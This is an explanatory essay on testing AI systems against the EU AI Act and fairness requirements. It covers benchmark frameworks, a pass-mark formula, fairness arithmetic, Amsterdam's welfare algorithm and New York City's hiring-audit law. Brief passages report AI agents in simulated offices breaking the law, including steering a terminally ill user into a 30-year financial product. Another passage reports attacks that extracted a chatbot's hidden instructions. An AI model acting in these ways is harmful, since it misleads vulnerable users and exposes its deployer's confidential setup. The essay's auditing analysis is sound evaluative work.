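A quicker way to get numbers is to match existing benchmarks to the law's requirements. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) did this for language models in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They derived technical requirements, such as "cyberattack resilience", from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, then matched those requirements to 27 benchmarks and other checks. They ran up to 23 benchmarks on each of 12 models, converted every result to a score between 0 and 1, and averaged the scores. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored highest. When the framework came out, a European Commission spokesperson welcomed it as a "first step" in translating the Act, according to The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations*.

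Newer models have replaced those 12, but the difficulties of turning clauses into tests remain. Guldimann and colleagues tested each model without the rest of the product, so they found no technical requirement for human oversight that they could test. They identified explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) as requirements, but found no adequate measure of either. As a proxy for interpretability, they measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy on questions such as trivia, and they acknowledged that this misses part of what interpretability means.

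The averages also need careful reading. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data because the available test could not detect memorised data in any of them. Those marks raised every total, but they are not evidence that the models protect privacy. Mistral-7B, a small French model, scored 0.40 for technical robustness and safety but 0.72 overall, helped by 0.99 for privacy and data governance. Guldimann and colleagues weighted the principles equally because the Act does not rank them. This is defensible, but a law that imposes several duties does not normally let a company make up for breaking one by doing well on another.

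COMPL-AI sets no score that counts as compliance, and it is not an official assessment. Its capability measures would also be mostly irrelevant to the benefits chatbot, because they cover school and professional subjects, common sense, truthfulness and computer programming. One test created for COMPL-AI is much closer to a testable claim. It consists of 74 yes-or-no questions, some of them deliberately misleading, and measures how often the model correctly denies being human. This behaviour follows almost directly from the Act's requirement that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and a failure is easy to recognise. An auditor could run the same questions on the finished chatbot with few changes.

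ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the suite on Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to their project page, *COMPL-AI*. They are also replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or that models may have seen in training. They warn that scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. The new list has 27 tasks under nine requirements. A third of the tasks measure general capability, including competition mathematics and fixing software bugs, and there are still none for human oversight or explainability. The team also plans to cover the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a set of voluntary commitments that model developers can use to show that they meet the Act's separate rules for these models.

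How much of that code could existing benchmarks cover? Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which large developers were using in their public reports. They had a language model sort the questions by the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that the code lists as sources of serious risk. To check the sorting, they compared it with expert labels on 597 questions. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

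| Capability or tendency in the Code of Practice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
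| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even where the benchmarks have many questions on a topic, the count overstates how well they cover it. Most of the questions on hallucination come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, though not knowing a date is a rather different mistake from inventing a court case. About 96 per cent of the questions on bias come from one benchmark, BBQ, so anything BBQ leaves out is almost entirely missing.

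The zeros support only the conclusion that in 2025 a developer could not show compliance with the code by pointing to popular public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues chose six benchmarks and left out those on programming and mathematics. They also acknowledge that developers commission specialised tests, often confidential, from outside organisations. The result concerns the code and not Article 15, but the wider lesson also applies to the benefits chatbot. People wrote these benchmarks for their own purposes, so a clause written later will match them only by chance.

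The alternative is to write tests from the clause itself. Aithos, a research organisation, has done this for provisions of the AI Act and of EU data protection law. CX Today's *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios* describes how AI agents work in simulated workplaces with email, calendars and customer databases, and receive realistic requests that could lead them to break the law. SecurityBrief UK reports that in one scenario, models steered a terminally ill user towards a 30-year financial product. Aithos found that each provision it tested was violated by more than half of the models in its sample, though not necessarily by the same models each time. These scenarios are much closer than exam questions to the conduct that the law regulates, but each verdict depends on Aithos's reading of a provision, and the models are tested in simulated offices rather than as deployed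 systems.

### A pass mark in code

Paul and Nandy's framework, Governance-as-Code, comes closer to the full procedure because it includes pass marks. It consists of 43 acceptance criteria for Articles 9 to 15 and a few related duties, each written as a rule that a computer evaluates as true or false. Some rules run before a new version is ready, some determine whether it may be released, and some keep running while people use the system. Each run records the result and the article it concerns.

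| Stage | Group of criteria | Number | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Data lineage | 7 | Where training data and reference documents come from |
| Before release | Risk registry | 8 | Changes that should trigger a new assessment |
| Release decision | Robustness testing | 9 | Resistance to attacks and deceptive questions |
| Release decision | Output monitoring | 5 | Differences between answers to different groups, and labelling of AI-generated content |
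| In use | Oversight | 7 | Which actions need human approval, and whether reviewers can keep up |
| In use | Audit logging | 7 | Whether records are complete, secure and searchable |

A computer can check a criterion without testing any behaviour. The 14 criteria on data lineage and audit logging apply to records, so they are what Buscemi and colleagues call controls. One is met if the model developer's summary of its training data exists in machine-readable form.

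The most interesting part is the rule for robustness, where the Act again says only "appropriate". Paul and Nandy calculate the pass mark as follows:

pass mark = max(floor, claimed baseline − tolerated loss)

The claimed baseline is the level stated in the provider's technical documentation. The tolerated loss is how far the system may fall short of that claim. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot withstands 95% of attacks, tolerates a loss of 3 percentage points, and accepts a floor of 90%. The claim minus the loss is 92%, which is above the floor, so it becomes the pass mark. All three inputs go on record with their sources, and an assessor can object that 3 points is too generous. The same arithmetic would work for accuracy.

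A weakness of the rule is that it sets a lower threshold for providers who claim less. The next table applies the rule to one chatbot that withstands 91% of attacks when tested, with the same tolerated loss and floor as before.

| Claimed baseline | Claim minus tolerated loss | Pass mark | Result for a system at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Fail |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Fail |
| 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Pass |
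| 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Pass |

Every row describes the same system with different paperwork. Raising the tolerated loss to 0.05 would have the same effect as lowering the claim from 0.95 to 0.93. Once the claim is down to 0.93, the floor sets the threshold, so a provider can't lower it further by claiming less. The floor is therefore the most important of the three numbers, and also the hardest to justify. No harmonised standard specifies one yet, and a general benchmark is unlikely to contain a minimum for advice on housing support. Until someone else sets the floor, the provider will probably choose it along with the other two numbers.

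Commercial pressure gives providers some reason not to claim too little. Customers can compare the accuracy levels that providers have to declare, and a provider that claims little may lose sales. But this helps only if customers have several providers to choose from and understand the figures.

The rule also merges two claims that would be better tested separately. The first is that the system performs as well as the provider said, and the second is that it performs well enough for its purpose. A chatbot that scores 0.91 against a claimed baseline of 0.95 fails the first and may pass the second, and a buyer would want to know both results. In the benefits example, the limit of 3 per cent came from the telephone advisers' record, so the software company could not change it by claiming less for its product.

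### Does the code find what auditors find?

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two company systems and compared the results with a manual audit, in which lawyers and engineers reviewed each system against the same articles. One was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day, and the other wrote marketing copy. The audit had confirmed eight problems with the chatbot and four with the copywriting system, and the code found all twelve. The chatbot's problems included reference documents that changed without a new assessment, human review of too few answers, and advice that varied with the user's apparent background. None had been flagged in the companies' existing documentation.

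For the chatbot, the manual audit took 72 hours and the automated one took 18. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the code had flagged, so almost all the time saved was in gathering evidence. This saving seems plausible, and useful for a company that changes its system every week and could not do a 72-hour audit each time.

The perfect agreement is harder to interpret. Paul and Nandy do not say who carried out the manual audit, or whether they had finished writing the criteria before they saw its findings. If they adjusted the code after seeing those findings, twelve out of twelve is much less impressive. Two systems is also a very small sample, as they acknowledge, and neither came from healthcare, education or law enforcement. They describe the failures as gaps relative to their own reading of the Act. An audit team with the same reading would tend to agree with the code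 even if a court later rejected that reading.

Paul and Nandy tested the advisory chatbot's robustness with 200 attacks. They report that 23 per cent of attempts to extract its hidden instructions and 8 per cent of attempts to obtain prohibited advice succeeded, and that both results failed the pass mark. But they give no baseline, tolerated loss or floor. The company had done no adversarial testing, so it isn't clear what claim could have supplied a baseline. Under the pass mark of 0.92 from the earlier example, the chatbot would just have passed on prohibited advice, because it withstood 92 per cent of those attempts. The verdict may well be right, but readers can't contest it without the three missing numbers.

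## What would show that a system treats groups fairly?

Like the accuracy clause, a fairness clause needs a measure, a pass mark and a reason for each. The measure is harder to choose, because the usual measures of fairness can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The employer and the supplier of the screening chatbot have already disagreed about two of them. A recruiter working through the chatbot's shortlist might propose a third, the share of passed applicants who are qualified. In that example's invented figures, 80 of the 90 first-language applicants who passed were qualified (89 per cent), compared with 40 of the 55 second-language applicants who passed (73 per cent). The recruiter would learn to trust a second-language applicant's pass less.

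To write the measures as formulas, let Ŷ = 1 if the system selects a person, Y = 1 if the person really has the quality the system looks for, and G be the person's group. For two groups, a and b:

- Equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b). The system selects the same share of each group. The four-fifths rule in US employment practice compares these rates.
- Equal error rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b), and P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = b). The system wrongly selects the same share of people who lack the quality (the false positive rate, or FPR) and misses the same share of people who have it (the false negative rate, or FNR).
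- Equal predictive value: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b). The same share of selections is correct in each group. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV.

The screening chatbot has equal error rates, since in each group it passes 10 per cent of the unqualified applicants and turns away 20 per cent of the qualified ones. Its selection rates and predictive values still differ between the groups, because half of the first-language applicants are qualified but only a quarter of the others are. The share of a group that has the quality being screened for is called its base rate.

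### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system correctly selects p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. If a share PPV of its selections is correct, it must also make (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong selections for every correct one. Dividing the wrong selections by the (1 − p) × N people who lack the quality gives the false positive rate:

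FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The next table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who have the quality | 500 | 200 |
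| Correctly selected | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly selected | 100 | 40 |
| People who lack the quality | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Someone in group A who lacks the quality is four times as likely to be selected as someone in group B who also lacks it. More data would not close this gap. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives the two exceptions, equal base rates and a system that never makes a false positive, but neither is common in practice.

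The formula accounts for much of the dispute over COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The journalists found that it was nearly twice as high, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. However, the base rates are calculated from arrests, so any bias in policing would affect them.

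### Choosing a measure by the harm

Since a system usually can't satisfy every measure, an auditor has to choose one and defend the choice. The best defence is to explain how the system's errors affect people. Chouldechova did this for a simple sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between two groups equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short penalties. If a high-risk label adds 100 days in custody, people in group A above who would not have reoffended serve 20 extra days on average, while those in group B serve 5, even though the label has equal predictive value for both groups.

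When selection brings help, as in medical screening, the people harmed are those the system misses, so the false negative rate matters more. Equal selection rates for men and women would make little sense for breast cancer, which is far more common in women. Equal rates are easier to defend when the records of who deserved selection are suspect. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US mortgage lending, where lenders have historically approved fewer Black applicants than equally qualified white ones. Equal predictive value mainly helps the official who acts on the result and needs a flag to mean the same thing for everybody.

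### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair algorithm

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to pick out welfare applications to investigate. That year the public also learned that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

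Two accounts describe Smart Check in detail. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the investigative newsroom's analysis of the model. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes the June 2025 story that Lighthouse Reports produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

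Amsterdam's caseworkers normally screen each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted an algorithm that would flag fewer people than the caseworkers did and be right more often.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions people can trace, and gave it 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. The city dropped some inputs in response to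 the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so any prejudice in the caseworkers' judgements could pass into it. The city also conceded that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56.

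As its measure of fairness, the city chose the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in that group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
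| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged (FPR) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The percentages imply base rates of about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. The city's choice of measure is defensible, but it made the problem look smaller. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people who had given no cause for investigation, they were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged, which is closer to the harm the city said it cared about.

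In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year's worth of recent applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the test showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

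The team then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In the standard version of the method, as Ionescu and colleagues set it out, each case with group s and outcome c gets the weight

w = P(s) × P(c) / P(s and c)

Suppose 20 per cent of cases concern non-Western applicants, 54 per cent of all cases were worth investigating, and 14 per cent of all cases fall into both groups. If group and outcome were unrelated, only 0.20 × 0.54 = 10.8 per cent would fall into both, so each case that does gets a weight of 10.8/14, or about 0.77. Non-Western applicants whose cases were not worth investigating get a weight above 1. After weighting, the two groups of applicants have the same base rate in the data, which makes the model less likely to treat them differently.

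It worked on the test data, where almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the disadvantage to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that the model might still discriminate against groups such as migrant women. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), an earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, makes the general point that equal error rates overall do not guarantee equal rates within subgroups.

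Ionescu and colleagues have since shown in simulations that reweighting can cause hidden harm. They generated 3,000 artificial datasets for each of several conditions, with accurate labels and base rates between 7 and 14 per cent. When the group with the higher base rate was also a minority, reweighting raised its false negative rate by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from serving this group worse, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The extra missed cases would be a serious harm in medicine, but a welfare applicant may be relieved to be missed, so the same statistical effect needs a different judgement there.

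### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, and the city to April to July.) The model was again biased, but the direction had reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying applications that should have been flagged.

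Lighthouse Reports gives a plausible explanation for the excess flags. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applications. A higher threshold could have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it, since there were fairly few wrong flags among the 1,600 applications to compare between men and women.

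In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this difficult to accept, and it does look odd in terms of fairness. Comparing a system with the existing process should probably count for as much as comparing how it treats different groups.

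The public record omits this history. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness* (a machine-translated title), lists the tool as "Out of use". The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after it stopped the pilot, but the entry still contains the argument for starting it.

| What the register entry states | What happened in the pilot |
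|---|---|
| The model treats groups more equally than the current process on almost all sensitive characteristics | It wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often |
| It judges better than staff which applications deserve investigation | It did no better than caseworkers |
| It leads to fewer unnecessary investigations | It flagged more applicants |

The statements in the left-hand column are based on tests from before the pilot, and may have been accurate summaries of those tests. But an auditor who relied on the register today would reach the wrong conclusion about how the system performed in use.

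The evidence against the model is good but not perfect. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the newsroom Lighthouse Reports designed tests for the city to run and received only totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, few public systems have had this much outside scrutiny. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which uses five years of real decisions to audit a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of working public-sector systems are rare.

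### Testing a system that writes text

Smart Check either flags an application or doesn't, so an auditor can count its errors. A chatbot that gives advice has no such outcome to count, so auditors usually test it with counterfactual probing. They write a request, make copies that differ only in one demographic cue, such as the user's age or a first name, send each copy to the chatbot many times, and compare the answers.

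The comparison requires something measurable. Paul and Nandy, whose automated checks for the AI Act appeared in the previous section, use eight features of the text:

| Feature | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Recommendation valence | How positive or negative the advice sounds |
| Risk framing | Words about caution relative to words about opportunity |
| Hedging | Rate of words such as "might" and "perhaps" |
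| Recommendation strength | Number of direct instructions |
| Register | School grade needed to read the answer |
| Claim density | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Qualification rate | Frequency of disclaimers and refusals |
| Numeric specificity | Explicit figures offered |

Testers vary the user's age band, income bracket, region or nationality, and apparent gender. For each feature, a statistical test checks whether the system's answers differ between groups by more than chance would explain. Because running eight tests raises the risk of a false alarm, the testers apply a correction that requires stronger evidence from each. The system passes only if no feature shows a significant difference, although passing does not prove that it is fair.

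Paul and Nandy sent 500 queries to the advisory chatbot from their first case study and found differences in three of the eight features. The clearest were in risk framing and recommendation strength, with p-values below 0.001. Some users got more cautious or less forceful advice for the same question. Such small p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not show how large the differences were or whether anyone was worse off.

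All eight features measure how an answer is worded, not what it recommends. "Ask for $120,000" and "Ask for $126,000" would score the same on every one, because numeric specificity counts figures and ignores their size. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) found this kind of difference in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. They asked four language models for advice on job negotiations, keeping the candidate's qualifications the same and signalling gender through first names and pronouns. Across 80,000 queries, every model suggested higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594.

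The models also advised men and women to ask for different things. When Born and colleagues had them rank 25 employment terms, remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance for men. Paul and Nandy's program would find no difference in tone if a model told a woman to ask for parental leave and a man to ask for stock options, as long as it was equally firm and cheerful with both. Paul and Nandy accept that their features will miss biases they do not measure. An auditor of career advice could also measure the amounts and topics in the advice.

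### The cue can change the verdict

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) also found that salary advice depended on gender, but the models it tested recommended higher salaries for women than for men. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. The way each study signalled gender may also explain the difference.

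Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts to test whether findings of bias depend on how a prompt signals the user's race or gender. They asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and gender through the same cues except dialect. For each of race and gender, at least two cues indicated bias in opposite directions, by more than the margin of error, in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. An audit with a single cue would have got the direction wrong in 32 per cent of cases for race and 23 per cent for gender, judged against the majority of cues.

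A cue that signals a user's group also changes other things about the prompt. Rewriting a request in African American Vernacular English changes its grammar and reading level, and one of the models, OLMo-2, answered requests in the dialect differently even though it never identified those users as Black. An explicit label isolates the group better but is less realistic. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models showed less net bias when the prompt gave a name than when it stated the person's group. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users would produce and reporting the result for each instead of an average. For a chatbot whose users never state their race, names and dialect seem more relevant than labels.

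### Is a difference always unfair?

Counterfactual probing as Paul and Nandy use it treats any significant difference as a failure. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this is often a mistake. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, and members of a persecuted religion have a stronger claim to asylum than members of a religion that is not persecuted. A chatbot that gave everyone the same answer in these cases would be wrong about the law. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences would get a perfect score on 32 of them.

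Their own benchmark pairs questions where the groups call for different answers with questions where they don't. One score is the share of questions of the first kind that the model gets right. The other falls when the model draws distinctions where none is justified. Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for it, but also distinguishes between them in 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. It scores 600/1,000 = 0.6 on the first measure and 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75 on the second.

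Some of the correct answers are matters of fact, such as what US law allows. Others depend on values, such as whether an employer should make a special effort to recruit Black teachers. An auditor who uses those questions also adopts the values behind their answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, ran the value-based questions on ten models, some of them recent. They suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They tried asking each model whether the difference mattered before asking for its decision. This method gave the best score for noticing differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. It is only a partial remedy, because giving a model the correct answer to the first question did not always improve its decision.

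Before testing, an auditor can sort requests by whether a person's group should affect the answer. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, used salary questions that already stated the job, location, education and experience, so race and gender had no legitimate bearing on the answer. Any consistent gap between groups in those answers is hard to defend. Paul and Nandy's result is more ambiguous because the attributes they vary include age and income, and a good adviser might well recommend more caution to someone who is close to retirement or has little money to lose.

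## What did New York City's compulsory bias audits reveal?

New York City's rules specify which fairness measure a bias audit must use. Under Local Law 144, the auditor of a hiring tool compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, without considering who was qualified. The city was the first jurisdiction to make such audits compulsory. Researchers have since collected the published results, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law.

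### Whom the law covers and what auditors calculate

The employer or employment agency that uses the tool must have it audited. The company that built the tool doesn't have to, although it can commission an audit and share it with customers. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs based at least part-time in a New York office and remote jobs attached to one. It applies to screening at any stage, but not to searching stored CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a job.

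Coverage also depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool. Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gave equal weight to the screening chatbot's output and a recruiter's opinion would not be covered.

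For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides the number selected in each group by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

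Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline from 1978, US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. In the example, 40 women is the minimum needed to reach 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal laws against discrimination at work, describes the guideline as "merely a rule of thumb".

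A low impact ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the question under civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. An impact ratio doesn't show this. A strength test for firefighters might have a low ratio for women and still be justified. A lottery would have ratios close to 1 but measure nothing about the applicants. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the federal protection against practices that disadvantage a group without openly targeting it. Employers may therefore worry less about a low ratio now than they did when the city wrote its rules.

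Local Law 144 uses the ratio but not the threshold. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 has complied once it publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's own sample audit, for an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", lists ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women without comment.

That sample also uses a different calculation, because the tool scores people instead of selecting them. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The result can be misleading, because few employers interview exactly the top half. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 men and 5 women. The published ratio for women would be 1, but the ratio of women's interview rate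 to men's would be 0.33.

The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. In the invented figures for the screening chatbot, 27.5 per cent of second-language applicants passed, compared with 45 per cent of the others, a ratio of 0.61. An auditor would not have to calculate this ratio, or the equivalent ratios for age and disability.

### What the published audits contained

The city keeps no central collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching the websites of employers, software companies and auditors. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one position. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation with a stance on hiring technology, but the team published its data and code so others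 can check the counts.

Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. The 53 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an audit laid out like one of the city's samples contains 23 ratios, and a very small group can easily fall below 0.8 by chance. When Gerchick and colleagues counted each breakdown separately (by sex, by race and by the combination), 23 per cent had a low ratio. In 41 per cent of those, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

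*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reported more favourable results from an earlier, smaller collection, in which nearly all audits reported ratios above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues put the figure at 96 per cent of 386 ratios. The two results are compatible because an audit with two dozen ratios needs only one low ratio to be counted in the 53 per cent.

Gerchick and colleagues also found many faults in the audits themselves. Most broke no rule, as a comparison with the city's requirements shows.

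| Finding | What the city's rules require | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 86% of audits had no identifiable date on which the employer first used the tool | The employer must publish the date | Employers, and weak enforcement |
| 54% had at least one ratio above 1 | The auditor must compare each group with the most selected one | Auditors |
| 62% did not identify the job | Nothing | Wording |
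| Some reports pooled data from several employers | The rules allow this | Wording |
| Some test data consisted of random numbers | The rules set no standard for test data | Wording and auditors |
| 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants | The auditor must report how many, but the ratios leave them out | Wording |

The city's definition divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, so no ratio should be above 1. A higher ratio appears when the auditor compares everyone with some other group, which can make a tool look better. If three groups have selection rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.42, the third has a ratio of 0.42/0.6 = 0.70 under the city's definition. Measured against the second group, it has a ratio of 0.42/0.5 = 0.84 and passes the four-fifths rule.

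Most of the audits with ratios above 1 were by DCI Consulting Group, of tools made by HireVue, which sells hiring software. DCI explained in those audits how it had combined the data, and its method sometimes produced a different comparison group. In the only other case, the auditor seems to have chosen the comparison group from those that made up more than 2 per cent of applicants, then published a ratio for a smaller group with a higher rate. The rules let auditors omit ratios for groups below 2 per cent, so figures for Native Hawaiians and American Indians were often missing.

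### Whose behaviour did the audits test?

The law is stricter in one respect than the EU AI Act's self-assessment, because it normally requires historical data from the tool's use on real applicants. Three-quarters of the 44 reports used such data. These records are much better evidence about the deployed system than a supplier's benchmark, if they come from the employer who publishes the audit.

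A reader often can't tell whether an audit's ratios describe the employer's own hiring. An employer is allowed to rely on other companies' data if it has contributed some of its own or has never used the tool before, and those companies may have been hiring for different jobs. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply to other employers, and the tool selects half of each group. A bank adds data on 100 men, of whom it selected 50, and 100 women, of whom it selected 30. The bank selected women at 0.6 times the rate of men, but the ratio in the pooled data is 0.996.

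Gerchick and colleagues found that HireVue audits published by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to report results from the same analyses. They could not establish why, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as an analysis that pooled data from several employers. Even so, a JetBlue applicant would struggle to learn from such an audit how JetBlue's own screening had treated people.

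An auditor can use test data, meaning any data not from real use of the tool, when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has not defined that phrase or set a standard for the quality of test data, and it says it left out the standard to allow flexibility in a fast-moving field. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data, and in another 9 per cent Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the kind of data. Some of the test data provided almost no information about the tools being audited. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a computer's random number function. Random scores favour no group, so the ratios will usually be close to 1 in a large sample, however the real tool behaves. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

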